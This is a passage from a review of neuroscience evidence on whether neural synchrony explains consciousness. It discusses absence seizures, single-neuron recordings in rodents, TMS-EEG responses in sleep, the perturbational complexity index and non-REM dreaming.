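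Local slow activity is thus not enough to abolish awareness. This is consistent with Blumenfeld's hypothesis if awareness fails only when slow waves are widespread, but the hypothesis would then be incomplete without specifying how widespread they must be. In seizures with preserved awareness, slow activity increased in only one other region, the orbitofrontal cortex, above the eyes, so the extent of the slow waves may well determine whether awareness is lost.

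### Changing synchrony or arousal from outside

The two explanations make opposite predictions about awareness when only synchrony or only arousal returns to normal. Excess synchrony would be the better explanation if awareness returned as synchrony between the thalamus and association cortex fell, while arousal remained depressed and slow waves continued. The network inhibition hypothesis would be better if awareness returned as arousal recovered, while synchrony stayed high. Researchers would need to measure synchrony at frequencies above the slow-wave range, because otherwise the same slow waves would count as evidence of both high synchrony and depressed arousal.

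A failure to recover awareness would be less informative. If excess synchrony and sleep-like cortical activity can each abolish awareness alone, removing the synchrony would not restore awareness in a patient whose cortex is still sleep-like, even if synchrony had contributed to the loss.

In *Electrical stimulation of a small brain area reversibly disrupts consciousness*, Koubeissi and colleagues (2014) found that stimulating a site near the left claustrum and anterior insula, deep in the side of the brain, disrupted consciousness and increased EEG synchrony within frontal and parietal networks. This shows that, even without a spreading seizure, synchrony can rise when consciousness is disrupted, but the current could have caused both effects independently.

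Other teams have tried to restore awareness during a seizure by stimulating the medial pulvinar, a part of the thalamus with extensive links to association cortex. Deutschová, Pizzo and colleagues, in *Ictal connectivity changes induced by pulvinar stimulation correlate with improvement of awareness*, found that changes in synchrony correlated with improved awareness. Bratu, El Youssef and colleagues (2025), in *Modulation of neural complexity and consciousness in temporal lobe seizures*, triggered seizures in eight patients by stimulating the hippocampus, and later triggered them again while also stimulating the pulvinar at 130 pulses a second.

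Bratu and colleagues compared 11 pairs of seizures. Scores on the consciousness scale improved with pulvinar stimulation in five pairs, stayed the same in five and worsened by one point in the other. Four of the unchanged pairs already had scores of 0, so they could not improve. Across all pairs, a smaller loss of permutation entropy was associated with a better score (a rank correlation of 0.77).

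The largest improvement, from 9 to 0, is doubtful because the seizure without pulvinar stimulation was triggered by a hippocampal current of 2 milliamperes, and the seizure with it by only 1. When the hippocampal current was 1 milliampere both times, the same patient scored 0 with or without pulvinar stimulation. Bratu and colleagues also did not measure synchrony directly, and they say that studies comparing entropy with connectivity are still needed.

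Blumenfeld's group has instead targeted the central lateral nucleus, a part of the thalamus involved in arousal. *Stimulation of the Thalamus for Arousal Restoral in Temporal Lobe Epilepsy (START)* reports a trial in five patients. During deep sleep, stimulating the nucleus on both sides of the brain made patients move more and weakened their EEG rhythms between 2 and 15 cycles a second. During seizures, a smartwatch tested how well patients responded. Three of the five were significantly impaired. Stimulation improved the performance of two of these three, one of them to the level seen outside seizures.

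A conference abstract on the same trial, by Blumenfeld, Yadav and colleagues, describes a phase in which neither patients nor researchers knew whether a seizure would bring real or sham stimulation of the thalamus. Two patients had completed this phase. One of them scored significantly higher on tests of responsiveness and memory in 16 seizures with real stimulation than in 12 with sham.

These results favour the network inhibition hypothesis, because a treatment chosen for its effect on arousal helped some patients during seizures. But the results come from very few people, and stimulation that arouses the cortex may also break up excessive synchrony. The trial's reported EEG recordings came from the scalp and hippocampus, so they cannot show whether synchrony between the thalamus and parietal cortex also fell.

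## Do individual neurons fire together in absence seizures?

The objection to synchrony theories treats an absence seizure as a case of hypersynchrony, and the main evidence for hypersynchrony is the EEG. But tall EEG waves show only that many cells share a rhythm, not how many fire in a given cycle or how closely their spikes coincide. Researchers have recorded individual neurons during absence seizures in awake rats and mice. In most areas they studied, neurons tend to follow the rhythm of the discharge, but many skip cycles, and some hardly follow it at all.

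### How the cortex and thalamus produce each spike and wave

The discharge arises in a loop between the cortex and the thalamus. Thalamocortical neurons send signals from the thalamus to the cortex, and cortical neurons send excitation back. Both also excite the reticular nucleus, a thin layer of inhibitory neurons around the thalamus, which inhibits the thalamocortical neurons.

For decades, the standard explanation was that bursts of spikes in the thalamus were the main driver of absence seizures. Inhibition lowers the voltage of a thalamocortical neuron, which primes its T-type calcium channels. When the inhibition fades, these channels open and the neuron fires a rapid burst. The burst excites the cortex and the reticular nucleus, which inhibits the thalamocortical neurons again, and the next cycle begins. Much of the evidence came from slices of thalamus in a dish. *Midline thalamic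 neurons show early hypersynchrony during absence seizures in mouse models* (Dulko, Kilianski and colleagues, 2026) describes how a single electrical pulse can make such slices oscillate for seconds. It also notes that ethosuximide, the first-choice drug for absence epilepsy, blocks T-type channels.

*Cortical drive and thalamic feed-forward inhibition control thalamic output synchrony* (McCafferty, David and colleagues, 2018) tested this explanation by recording 139 thalamocortical neurons during 4,214 seizures in awake rats with inherited absence epilepsy. The neurons fired about half as often during seizures as between them, and they produced bursts in only about 16 per cent of cycles. Blocking T-type channels in the thalamocortical neurons did not affect the seizures. Blocking them in the reticular nucleus halved the number and total duration of seizures, and blocking them in the cortex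 reduced seizures by 36 per cent.

The cycle that McCafferty and colleagues propose instead starts in the cortex:

1. Cortical neurons fire and excite both the thalamocortical neurons and the reticular nucleus.
2. Some thalamocortical neurons respond, usually with single spikes. Their firing peaks about 15 milliseconds before the spike in the EEG and excites the cortex in return.
3. Firing in the reticular nucleus peaks about 9 milliseconds after the EEG spike. The resulting inhibition keeps the thalamocortical neurons quiet for most of the remaining cycle.
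4. The cortex starts the next cycle, perhaps with help from the thalamic spikes it has just received.

The sharp spike in the EEG therefore corresponds to a period of firing and the slow wave to a period of near silence, as *From Physiology to Pathology of Cortico-Thalamo-Cortical Oscillations* also describes. Thalamocortical neurons fire less even though the cortex excites them. *Clinical and experimental insight into pathophysiology, comorbidity and therapy of absence seizures* suggests this is because the cortex excites the reticular nucleus more strongly, so inhibition outweighs excitation.

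A thalamocortical neuron fired only 0.85 spikes per cycle on average, and 45 per cent of these neurons were silent in more than half of the cycles. Their combined output was still strong and rhythmic because the neurons that fired in a given cycle tended to fire at about the same time.

The timing of this output also helps cause the seizure. When Sorokin, Davidson and colleagues (2017) made thalamocortical neurons on one side of the brain fire in a phasic pattern, with spikes grouped together, seizures started on both sides. Switching the neurons to steadier, tonic firing stopped seizures.

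### Weak correlations can produce a tall wave

Neurons that often skip cycles can produce a tall wave because the EEG combines so many of them. Suppose an electrode averages N signals. Each signal has variance σ², which measures how much it fluctuates, and any two signals have a correlation of r. The variance of the average is

Var(average) = σ² [ r + (1 − r)/N ]

The formula follows from the variance of the sum of the signals, which contains N terms of σ², one for each signal, and N(N − 1) terms of rσ², one for each ordered pair. Dividing the total by N² gives the formula. As N grows, the part that comes from shared activity, r, stays the same, while the independent part shrinks because unrelated fluctuations cancel out.

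With r = 0.01 and N = 10,000, the shared part is 0.01 and the independent part is 0.000099, so the shared part is about 100 times as large. One of these signals would explain only 0.01 per cent of the variance in another, yet their average would consist almost entirely of the common rhythm. With 100 signals, the two parts would be about equal, so a researcher who recorded a few dozen neurons could easily miss a rhythm that dominates the EEG.

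Waves can also grow much taller without neurons firing closely together. If the correlation between any two signals rose from 0.01 to 0.09, which is still weak, the waves would typically triple in size.

The formula assumes that every pair has the same correlation, which is never true of a real brain. The EEG also reflects input currents more than spikes, and shared input can make the voltages of many neurons rise and fall together without making most of them fire. A spike-and-wave discharge is therefore compatible with both near-simultaneous firing and sparse, loosely timed firing.

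### Lower but more rhythmic firing in awake rats

McCafferty, Gruenbaum and colleagues (2023), in *Decreased but diverse activity of cortical and thalamic neurons*, examined 165 neurons in the part of the rat cortex that processes touch and 163 in the thalamus. They used the same strain of rats as the 2018 study and showed that these rats almost never respond to a tone during a seizure. During seizures, average firing fell from 4.5 to 3.5 spikes a second in the cortex and from 13.2 to 9.1 in the thalamus. The thalamic figures come from a reanalysis of earlier recordings, so they are not independent support for the 2018 result.

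The averages conceal four different patterns:

| Firing during the seizure | Cortical neurons | Thalamic neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Lower throughout | 37% | 47% |
| Higher throughout | 9% | 4% |
| Brief peak at the start | 28% | 17% |
| No clear change | 26% | 32% |

Neurons with each of the four patterns fired more rhythmically during seizures. Rhythmicity here is the average interval between a neuron's spikes divided by the standard deviation of those intervals, so it is higher when firing is more regular. It rose from 0.53 to 0.85 in the cortex and from 0.42 to 0.70 in the thalamus.

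Rhythmic firing is not the same as synchrony, since two neurons can each keep a steady rhythm and still be out of step. But the neurons in these rats also shared a preferred time. Their firing peaked at the spike in the EEG and fell below its usual level during the wave. The team expressed the overall change in firing rate as

ΔS = (PS − TD) × F

PS is the number of extra spikes per cycle around the EEG spike, TD is the number of missing spikes per cycle during the wave, and F is the number of cycles per second. At about 7 cycles per second, the fall in cortical firing means the average neuron lost about one spike every seven cycles.

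Absence seizures do not seem to require reduced firing. Khan, Chopra and colleagues (2024), in *Neuronal rhythmicity and cortical arousal in a mouse model of absence epilepsy*, recorded 36 cortical neurons in 19 awake mice. Firing again became more rhythmic during seizures, but the average rate did not change.

In *Heterogeneity of ictal firing during generalized seizures in the awake cortex*, Sere, Nagy and colleagues (2026) found even more mixed results in 52 cortical neurons from rats and mice. During seizures, 42 per cent fired more, 33 per cent fired less and 25 per cent showed no significant change. The neurons that fired most between seizures also tended to fire most during them.

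Locking to the discharge varied just as much. Sere and colleagues measured it by the length of the average phase vector, from 0 (no locking) to 1 (perfect locking). All the pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex, showed some locking. The value was 0.59 for those that fired more during seizures but only about 0.2 for the others. Some inhibitory neurons fired vigorously but had almost no preferred phase. The team recorded from areas where seizures probably begin in these animals, so the weak locking is unlikely to come from recording in areas the seizures barely reached.

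### Synchrony across 26 brain structures

Dulko and colleagues did a much broader survey, recording about 2,000 neurons in 26 brain structures. They used two strains of mice with absence seizures, C3H/HeJ and stargazer, which have different mutations. They recorded 433 seizures in 28 C3H/HeJ mice and 1,521 in 21 stargazer mice.

Average firing rates changed little during seizures in either strain, although some neurons consistently fired more. In most structures, neurons fired in time with the seizure discharge, at 5 to 6 cycles a second. The team tested whether firing rates alone could explain this by shuffling the spike counts in time while keeping the average rate the same. The basal ganglia and caudate putamen showed no significant locking to this rhythm in C3H/HeJ mice.

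The team also calculated how strongly spike counts were correlated between pairs of neurons. They counted spikes in 25-millisecond bins for neurons in the same structure, and in 50-millisecond bins for neurons in different structures to allow for longer delays. In C3H/HeJ mice, correlations between structures increased during seizures for every pair of structures, and the largest increases mostly involved the thalamus. Dulko and colleagues conclude that changes in synchrony, not in firing rate, are the hallmark of these seizures.

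These increases justify the word "hypersynchrony", but the neurons' firing is still far from perfectly synchronized. The largest average increase in correlation between two structures was 0.28, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Only 21 per cent of correlations in C3H/HeJ mice exceeded 0.15, and only 6 per cent in stargazer mice exceeded 0.1. As the pooling calculation shows, correlations this small are more than enough to produce tall waves.

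Some neurons synchronised before the seizure was visible in the EEG. In C3H/HeJ mice, neurons in about a third of the structures were firing rhythmically by then, and clusters of thalamic neurons were synchronised up to 500 milliseconds before the seizure began. The local field potential often showed no clear rhythm at this stage. So a field recording can miss synchrony between nearby neurons, just as it can make weakly correlated neurons look tightly synchronised.

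Fogerson and Huguenard (2018), in *Thalamic Synchrony and Its Interruption During Absence Seizures*, had already seen something similar with a different method and a third strain of mice. They filmed calcium levels, which rise when a neuron fires, at 50 frames a second. The signals in the thalamus were weak, but they rose and fell with every cycle of the seizure, and in some cases this rhythm started 500 milliseconds before the seizure did. Signals this weak might come from single spikes, or from voltage changes too small to cause a spike, which would explain how a sparsely firing thalamus can still have a strong common rhythm.

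The early thalamic synchrony is hard to reconcile with the cortical focus theory, which holds that absence seizures start in the touch area of the cortex and spread from there. *Interpretable Machine Learning Identifies an Emergent Absence Seizure Mechanism* notes that recent recordings show little or no excess excitability in this area as a seizure begins. In C3H/HeJ mice, the touch area also fired later in each cycle than several other structures, which does not fit easily with the cortical drive that McCafferty and colleagues described in rats. But Dulko and colleagues timed the start of each seizure from the motor cortex, so another cortical area could have become involved earlier.

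The team also electrically stimulated the middle of the thalamus. One second of stimulation at 6 pulses a second often started a seizure, while stimulation at 100 pulses a second tended to stop one. This is evidence that the rhythm in this region helps cause the discharge. It does not show that the seizures normally start in the thalamus, because low-frequency stimulation of the cortex can also trigger them.

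### An exception in the visual cortex

Calcium imaging in the visual cortex of stargazer mice seems to contradict the other results. A team filmed 1,366 neurons in 15 awake mice. During seizures, about 82 per cent of the neurons were less active, 6 per cent were more active and 12 per cent did not change significantly. The average correlation between two neurons fell from 0.16 between seizures to 0.09 during them, even after a correction for the lower activity.

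The team also measured small patches of tissue between cell bodies, where the fibres of many neurons overlap. Correlations between these patches fell too, from 0.81 to 0.62, but remained much higher than those between individual neurons. Many neurons may therefore still have received similar input without firing at the same time.

One likely reason for the low correlations is that the imaging was too slow. The team compared neurons at a resolution of about 200 milliseconds, but one cycle of a stargazer seizure lasts only about 180. A simple example shows how much this can matter. Two neurons follow a rhythm with a cycle of 200 milliseconds. Each fires one spike in half of the cycles, independently of the other, at a random moment within the same 50-millisecond window. The correlation between their spike counts depends on the width of the bins:

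| Bin width | Correlation |
|---|---|
| 200 ms (one full cycle) | 0 |
| 50 ms (the firing window) | 0.43 |
| 25 ms | 0.20 |
| 5 ms | 0.04 |

The spikes are the same in every row. A 200-millisecond bin shows only whether each neuron fired in a given cycle, which in this example the two neurons do independently. With 50-millisecond bins, we can see that both neurons tend to fire in the same part of the cycle. With 5-millisecond bins, the correlation almost disappears again, because the neurons rarely fire at exactly the same moment. For their pairwise measurements, Dulko and colleagues used the two intermediate widths, which are well suited to detecting a shared tendency to fire in one part of the cycle.

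Slow imaging cannot be the whole explanation, though. The imaging team also recorded the spikes of 16 neurons electrically and compared them with the EEG in 20-millisecond steps. Only two fired preferentially around the EEG spikes.

The brain area probably matters as well. Sere and colleagues recorded from the motor cortex of the same strain of mice, and the pyramidal neurons there did lock to the discharge, so the stargazer mutation itself is unlikely to explain the weak synchrony in the visual cortex. Most plausibly, the seizure's rhythm controls neurons tightly in some areas and only loosely in others. However, both electrical samples were small. A direct test would record spikes from the visual and motor cortex in the same animals during the same seizures.

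### How far the objection can rely on absence seizures

In rodents, absence seizures involve widespread synchrony between neurons, at roughly 5 to 8 cycles a second and with a precision of tens of milliseconds. If the animals are unconscious during the seizures, this refutes the claim that any widespread synchrony suffices for consciousness.

The recordings do not support the stronger idea that a seizure produces the greatest possible synchrony. Thalamocortical neurons skip many cycles, some cortical neurons have almost no preferred phase, and most correlations between structures are modest. This further weakens Tononi and Koch's point about maximal binding. Binding by gamma synchrony also depends on finer timing, since one cycle at 40 cycles a second lasts only 25 milliseconds. A synchrony theorist could therefore argue that an absence seizure has too little of the relevant synchrony. This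 remains unsettled by the recordings, because none of these teams compared gamma synchrony between distant areas during seizures with that during normal waking.

The recordings also don't separate the effects of synchrony from those of silence, because neurons that fire in a shared rhythm also pause together. Average firing rates in the mice were normal, which suggests that a general shutdown of the brain doesn't cause the unresponsiveness, but the pauses within each cycle still could. The tonic phase of a convulsion separates the two better, although its synchrony is less certain.

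Reduced arousal is another possible cause. In rats, high-frequency EEG activity began to decline 40 to 60 seconds before a seizure, and cortical neurons gradually fired less often and more rhythmically. Khan and colleagues found signs of falling arousal in mice about 10 seconds before a seizure. The animals were therefore no longer fully alert when the discharge began, so not every difference from normal waking can be attributed to synchrony.

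Neurons take part in these seizures in different ways, which also complicates Tononi's explanation that seizures leave the brain with very few states. This variety does not by itself give the brain many states, because a thousand neurons with different roles would still produce only one pattern if they repeated those roles in every cycle.

Some evidence suggests that the roles do change. McCafferty and colleagues reported in 2018 that individual thalamocortical neurons could fire very differently from one seizure to the next. When the visual cortex team recorded the same neurons on different days, a neuron had a 44 per cent chance of switching between lower, higher and unchanged activity during seizures. To find out whether the repertoire shrinks, researchers would have to record many neurons at once and compare how many distinct patterns the neurons produce during a seizure and during normal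 waking.

All of this cellular evidence comes from rodents, whose discharges are faster than those of children. The two strains that Dulko and colleagues studied had very similar EEGs, but their neurons fired in a different order within each cycle, so a similar EEG does not guarantee similar activity in individual cells. Sere and colleagues recorded from adult animals, although absence epilepsy mainly affects children, and they consider it unfeasible to record single neurons in patients during seizures. The claim that neurons are hypersynchronous in children still rests on the EEG and on the comparison with rodents.

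## What the cortex loses in deep sleep

In deep sleep, as in an absence seizure, neurons that fire in a shared slow rhythm also fall silent together, so researchers cannot tell from a recording of the rhythm whether the synchrony or the silence matters. Sleep is much more practical to study, though, because researchers can send a pulse into a sleeping person's cortex, follow its effects, then wake the person and ask what they were experiencing. In these experiments, the sleeping cortex still reacts strongly to a pulse, but the response either stays near the stimulated site or looks much the same everywhere.

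### One cycle of the slow oscillation

The slow oscillation arises largely within the cortex. Ishii, Taweesedt and colleagues (2024), in *From macro to micro*, cite experiments in which it continued after the connected part of the thalamus had been destroyed. Each cycle has four steps:

1. *Firing starts.* During the silent phase, synapses still release small amounts of transmitter at random. Sometimes enough of these tiny inputs coincide to make a neuron fire, most often in layer 5, one of the deep layers of the cortex.
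2. *Firing spreads.* Excitatory connections within the cortex recruit other neurons, which fire at about the rates of quiet wakefulness, often with gamma activity.
3. *Firing undermines itself.* Calcium and sodium build up inside the active neurons and open potassium channels. Potassium then flows out, which pulls the voltage away from the firing threshold. Meanwhile, heavily used synapses transmit less and less.
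4. *The neurons fall silent.* Once excitation can no longer overcome these effects, firing stops. The potassium currents fade, the synapses recover and the next cycle can begin.

Researchers call the cortex in deep sleep bistable because it switches between firing and silence and cannot keep firing for long. In a waking brain, arousal systems in the brainstem and elsewhere keep the potassium currents weak. These systems become less active as a person falls asleep.

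The silence travels across the cortex as a wave, usually from front to back, and many waves involve only some areas. Olcese, Oude Lohuis and Pennartz (2018), in *Sensory Processing Across Conscious and Nonconscious Brain States*, add that early in the night, when people most often report no experience, the firing phases are shorter and more synchronous than later on.

Deep sleep is a better test than coma of whether neural synchrony suffices for consciousness. A coma usually follows an injury that may have killed neurons, cut connections or reduced activity throughout the brain, and any of these could explain the loss of consciousness. A sleeping cortex is healthy and active, and researchers can compare the same person awake and asleep within minutes.

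### Sending a pulse through the sleeping cortex

Transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS) uses a coil held against the head to send a brief magnetic pulse through the skull. The pulse induces an electric field that makes neurons fire, mainly near the surface of the brain. Ziemann, Bai and colleagues (2026) report in *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG* that the field of a typical figure-of-eight coil falls to half its maximum within 1.2 to 1.4 centimetres of the cortical surface.

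Marcello Massimini, Tononi and colleagues used TMS to test whether areas of the sleeping cortex can still affect one another. In *Breakdown of cortical effective connectivity during sleep* (2005), they stimulated the premotor cortex, towards the front of the brain, in six people who were falling asleep, and recorded the response with 60 scalp electrodes. Masking noise kept the participants from noticing the pulses, so the responses were not reactions to the sound of the coil clicking.

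When the participants were awake, activity appeared under the coil after about 15 milliseconds. Waves at 20 to 35 cycles a second followed during the first 100 milliseconds, then waves at 8 to 12 cycles a second until about 300 milliseconds. The site of strongest activity kept moving between areas in both hemispheres.

In non-REM sleep, the first wave was about twice as tall, but the fast waves disappeared and the whole response ended within 150 milliseconds. The strongest activity stayed at the stimulated site in all six people. The change was gradual, and in the lightest stage of sleep, activity still crossed to the matching area in the other hemisphere but soon died out.

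During sleep, stronger pulses over the sensorimotor cortex, at more than 130 per cent of the strength needed to make a muscle twitch, produced a full slow wave that spread over most of the cortex "like an oil-spot". In people who were awake, the same pulses still produced a varied sequence of activity in different areas. The spread during sleep differs from the earlier results, which might suggest that sleep cuts the cortex into separate pieces. The team reported the findings with stronger pulses in *Triggering sleep slow waves by transcranial magnetic stimulation* (2007), and a later review, *Slow waves, synaptic plasticity and information processing* (Massimini, Tononi and Huber, 2009), describes the response in more detail.

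The sleeping cortex can therefore still transmit activity over long distances, but it seems to lose the ability to respond differently in different places. In Tononi's terms, the response to the weak pulse shows a loss of integration, and the response to the strong pulse shows a loss of differentiation. Bistability could explain both, because any strong local activity would trigger the silent phase. The silence would then stay local or spread depending on how many neurons the pulse activates.

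### The perturbational complexity index

To compare such responses across people, Casali and colleagues (2013), in *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior*, introduced the perturbational complexity index, or PCI. Like neural complexity, it is meant to be high only when a system is both integrated and differentiated, but it uses the brain's response to a pulse instead of its spontaneous activity. The calculation has four steps:

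1. Apply many pulses to the same site and average the EEG over the first 300 milliseconds after each one. Activity with no consistent timing relative to the pulse mostly cancels out.
2. Estimate which parts of the cortex produced the averaged signal. For each part and each moment, write 1 if the pulse caused significant activity and 0 if it did not.
3. Compress the resulting table of 1s and 0s with the Lempel-Ziv method, which counts how many distinct patterns are needed to build it.
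4. Divide this count by the count expected for a random table of the same size with the same share of 1s.

As a formula, this is

PCI = c log₂ L / (L H), where H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Here c is the number of distinct patterns, L is the number of entries in the table and p is the share of 1s. A large random table would score about 1. Without the correction, a table with very few 1s would score low partly because there was so little activity to record.

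A simplified example with four areas and six moments shows why both kinds of sleep response score low:

| Response | Area 1 | Area 2 | Area 3 | Area 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asleep, weak pulse | 110000 | 000000 | 000000 | 000000 |
| Asleep, strong pulse | 111100 | 111100 | 111100 | 111100 |
| Awake | 110000 | 011010 | 001101 | 010011 |

The first row is nearly all 0s, and the second repeats one pattern four times, so both are easy to compress. The third takes more information to describe because each area responds differently. In one volunteer, Casali and colleagues found a PCI of 0.51 in waking, 0.21 for a weak pulse during sleep and 0.23 for a strong one. The strong pulse produced a synchronised wave across the whole cortex but scored almost as low as the weak pulse, whose response never left the stimulated area.

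The wider results, from 208 sessions with 52 people, followed the same pattern:

| Condition | PCI |
|---|---|
| Awake, healthy | 0.44–0.67 |
| Non-REM sleep | 0.18–0.28 |
| Midazolam | 0.23–0.31 |
| Propofol | 0.13–0.30 |
| Xenon | 0.12–0.31 |
| Vegetative state | 0.19–0.31 |
| Minimally conscious state | 0.32–0.49 |
| Locked-in syndrome | 0.51–0.62 |

People with locked-in syndrome are conscious but almost completely paralysed. Neither the stimulated site nor the strength of the pulse significantly affected the waking values. One person had a PCI of 0.46 in REM sleep and reported a dream on waking, which suggests that the index does not simply measure whether someone is awake.

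Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues (2016) then looked for a threshold in 150 people who could say whether they had been conscious (*Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity*). The best threshold separated the conscious from the unconscious conditions without error. *Quantifying arousal and awareness in altered states of consciousness* gives its value as 0.31.

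A threshold usually does better on the data used to choose it than on new cases, so the results in other patients are more informative. The threshold identified 36 of 38 minimally conscious patients (94.7 per cent) as conscious. *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients* tested it on an independently collected sample, in which 11 of 12 such patients scored above the threshold.

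Some patients in a vegetative state also scored above the cutoff, 9 of 43 in the first study and 4 of 11 in the second. They may have been conscious but unable to show it, or the index may have been wrong. Because these patients cannot report whether they were conscious, their scores are not evidence for or against the index.

PCI results are strong evidence that consciousness goes with varied, widespread responses, but they do not favour integrated information theory over Singer's account. Singer holds that consciousness needs assemblies that form selectively and change quickly, so his account also implies that a brain responding to every pulse with the same wave should not be conscious.

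### A failure that the EEG can hide

A passive recording shows which states a brain enters, but not which others it could enter. It also cannot easily show whether two areas whose activity rises and falls together influence each other or both follow a third. In non-REM sleep, long-distance theta synchrony increases, yet a weak pulse fails to travel. Two areas can thus be more synchronised at one frequency while having less effect on each other.

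Stimulation can also reveal bistability when the EEG shows no slow waves. Tononi and Massimini report that pulses during non-REM sleep always triggered a stereotyped silence, even when the EEG was low in amplitude and apparently stable. In stage 2, a lighter stage of non-REM sleep, repeated pulses abruptly shifted the EEG into the pattern of deep sleep. Slow-wave activity increased up to eightfold near the coil and doubled across the whole scalp. The same method never triggered a slow wave in awake subjects.

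The cortex can therefore lose its ability to respond in varied ways before large-scale slow synchrony appears. This suggests that the synchrony of deep sleep is more a symptom of bistability than its cause. But the pulse itself makes many neurons fall silent together, so the experiment does not show that silence would have the same effect without synchrony. It also does not show whether the sleepers were conscious during those quiet stretches of EEG.

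### Does a silent period always end the response?

In animal experiments, researchers can record how individual neurons respond to a pulse. *General Anesthesia Disrupts Complex Cortical Dynamics in Response to Intracranial Electrical Stimulation* found that PCI in rats fell sharply under general anaesthesia, and that brief periods of apparent neuronal silence, inferred from a drop in high-frequency EEG activity, seemed to prevent complex responses. In slices of ferret cortex, a pulse during sleep-like activity also triggered a silent phase and disrupted the complex response seen in a wake-like state.

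Results from awake mice complicate this explanation. In *Cortico-thalamo-cortical interactions modulate electrically evoked EEG responses in mice*, Claar, Rembado and colleagues (2023) stimulated the cortex electrically while recording from 30 electrodes on the skull and hundreds of neurons in the cortex and thalamus. After a pulse to the deep layers of the motor cortex, nearby neurons fired within 25 milliseconds, stopped firing for an average of 125 milliseconds, and then started again. Neurons in the thalamus went through the same sequence, and a second large wave appeared in the EEG about 180 milliseconds after the pulse.

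The response continued after a silence of more than a tenth of a second. Claar and colleagues infer that bursts of spikes from the thalamus restarted activity in the cortex. Under the anaesthetic isoflurane, the sequence of silence and renewed firing disappeared, along with the late EEG wave, and the response became much simpler.

The silence in awake mice was mostly local, and few neurons in distant cortical areas changed their firing. The rest of the brain may therefore have functioned normally, which is impossible when a slow wave silences most of the cortex. The late EEG wave is also an unreliable sign of consciousness, because it shrank when the mice ran, and a running mouse is presumably conscious.

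It may matter whether activity after the silence still depends on activity before it. Recordings from inside the skulls of people in early non-REM sleep support this. After the silence that followed a pulse, cortical activity returned to roughly its waking level, but its timing was no longer consistently related to the pulse. In an awake mouse, by contrast, the thalamus seems to link the activity before and after the silence.

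Synchrony has a more complicated role than the original objection suggests. The sleeping cortex has too much synchrony in that large populations of neurons fall silent together, but too little in that the pulse no longer sets the timing of later activity.

*A computational approach to evaluate how molecular mechanisms impact large-scale brain activity* simulated sleep in a whole-brain model by increasing a single parameter from 5 to 120 picoamperes. The parameter controls how much each spike reduces an excitatory neuron's excitability, an effect similar to that of the potassium currents. This cellular change alone lowered PCI in the model. The result does not show whether silence or synchrony was responsible, because stronger currents of this kind tend to produce both.

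### Dreams in non-REM sleep

People woken from non-REM sleep often report dreams, which makes the experiments harder to interpret. According to *Evoked Alpha Power is Reduced in Disconnected Consciousness During Sleep and Anesthesia*, people report no experience in 58 per cent of awakenings from stage 2 and 77 per cent from stage 3, the deepest stage. Nearly a quarter of awakenings from deep sleep therefore do not fit the assumption that a brain full of slow waves is unconscious.

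These dreams also allow a better experiment, in which researchers compare consciousness with its absence within the same stage of sleep. In the study that supplied the sleep recordings for that paper, researchers delivered pulses over the parietal cortex of people in non-REM sleep, then woke and questioned them. The original analysis covered 187 awakenings of six people. They described an experience in 37 per cent of cases, remembered having one but not its content in 21 per cent, and reported none in 42 per cent.

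When the sleepers reported no experience, the pulses before the awakening had produced a larger negative wave, a sign of greater bistability. When they reported an experience, alpha activity had stayed phase-locked to the pulse for longer (a median of 190 milliseconds, compared with 159). Gamma phase locking lasted almost equally long in both cases (59 and 57 milliseconds). Someone who links consciousness to gamma synchrony might have expected a difference, although phase locking to a pulse is not the same as synchrony between distant areas.

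The differences did not appear in responses recorded two minutes earlier, so they seem to reflect the sleeper's condition just before waking. This makes it less likely that consciousness merely varied with the general depth of sleep. But the sample was very small, and the alpha result was only moderately strong (p = 0.028 on a one-sided test).

Spontaneous activity also suggests local differences. In *The neural correlates of dreaming* (2017), Siclari and colleagues repeatedly woke people during high-density EEG recordings. In both REM and non-REM sleep, reports of dreaming followed a local drop in slow activity over a region at the back of the cortex. By monitoring this "hot zone", the team could predict whether a sleeper woken from non-REM sleep would report a dream. A person can therefore be dreaming while much of the cortex shows slow waves.

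The complexity of the spontaneous EEG did not track dreaming in the same way. Aamodt and colleagues, in *EEG Lempel-Ziv complexity varies with sleep stage, but does not seem to track dream experience* (2023), found that complexity fell as non-REM sleep deepened. Within stage 2, however, it did not differ significantly between awakenings with and without dreams, and it was not related to how vivid or varied people said their dreams were. This result does not fit the simple claim that more complex activity means richer experience. It is less of a problem for Tononi, because the complexity of spontaneous signals does not measure how areas affect one another, and an average over the scalp could miss a change in a small region.

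All these studies rely on what people say after waking. Someone may forget a dream within seconds, or have an experience too simple to describe. *Immersive NREM2 dreaming preserves subjective sleep depth against declining sleep pressure* (2026) found that people felt they had slept more deeply when they reported an experience than when they reported none. One possible explanation in the paper is that some reports of "nothing" reflect a minimal experience, such as a bare sense of presence or of time passing. If this is common, comparing dreaming with dreamless sleep partly means comparing rich experience with minimal experience.

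### How silence and synchrony could work together

Deep sleep counts against the claim that widespread slow synchrony is enough for consciousness, but the loss of consciousness could come from the synchrony or from the silences that accompany it. If every cortical neuron fell silent for 200 milliseconds in each second, at random times, about 20 per cent would be silent at any moment and the other 80 per cent could carry on the network's activity. If the silences coincided, the whole network would stop for 200 milliseconds in each second, even though average firing could be the same. Silence might therefore cause the loss, while synchrony determines how much of the cortex falls silent at once.

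Even unsynchronised silences could be harmful in a bistable cortex, because a group of neurons that became strongly active would tend to fall silent soon afterwards. This could cut off a new assembly just as it began to influence others. Consciousness could then fail without widespread slow synchrony, which is one way to interpret the stereotyped responses during quiet stretches of EEG.

The dream results make it unlikely that slow synchrony is harmful wherever it occurs. They are also a problem for the refined synchrony claim if it requires most of the cortex to be desynchronised. Singer could require a desynchronised background only in the areas that support the experience, but would then have to identify those areas.

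Researchers could separate the effects of synchrony and silence by imposing a rhythm of about 1 cycle a second on an animal's cortex while using drugs to weaken the potassium currents that bring on the silent phase. If neurons kept firing throughout each cycle and a pulse still produced a varied, long-lasting response, silence would better explain the loss of such responses in sleep. If the response became stereotyped despite the continued firing, synchrony itself would be the cause.

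## Is awareness always lost when slow rhythms dominate?

People woken from deep sleep sometimes report dreams, so slow waves over much of the cortex do not rule out experience. The objection to synchrony theories depends on at least some people being unconscious during generalised seizures, but observers see only that a child stops responding and later remembers nothing. Both could happen to a child who was still having experiences. Some children are also awake and clearly acting with purpose while their EEG shows far stronger slow waves than a typical child's.

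### Unresponsive, forgetful or unconscious

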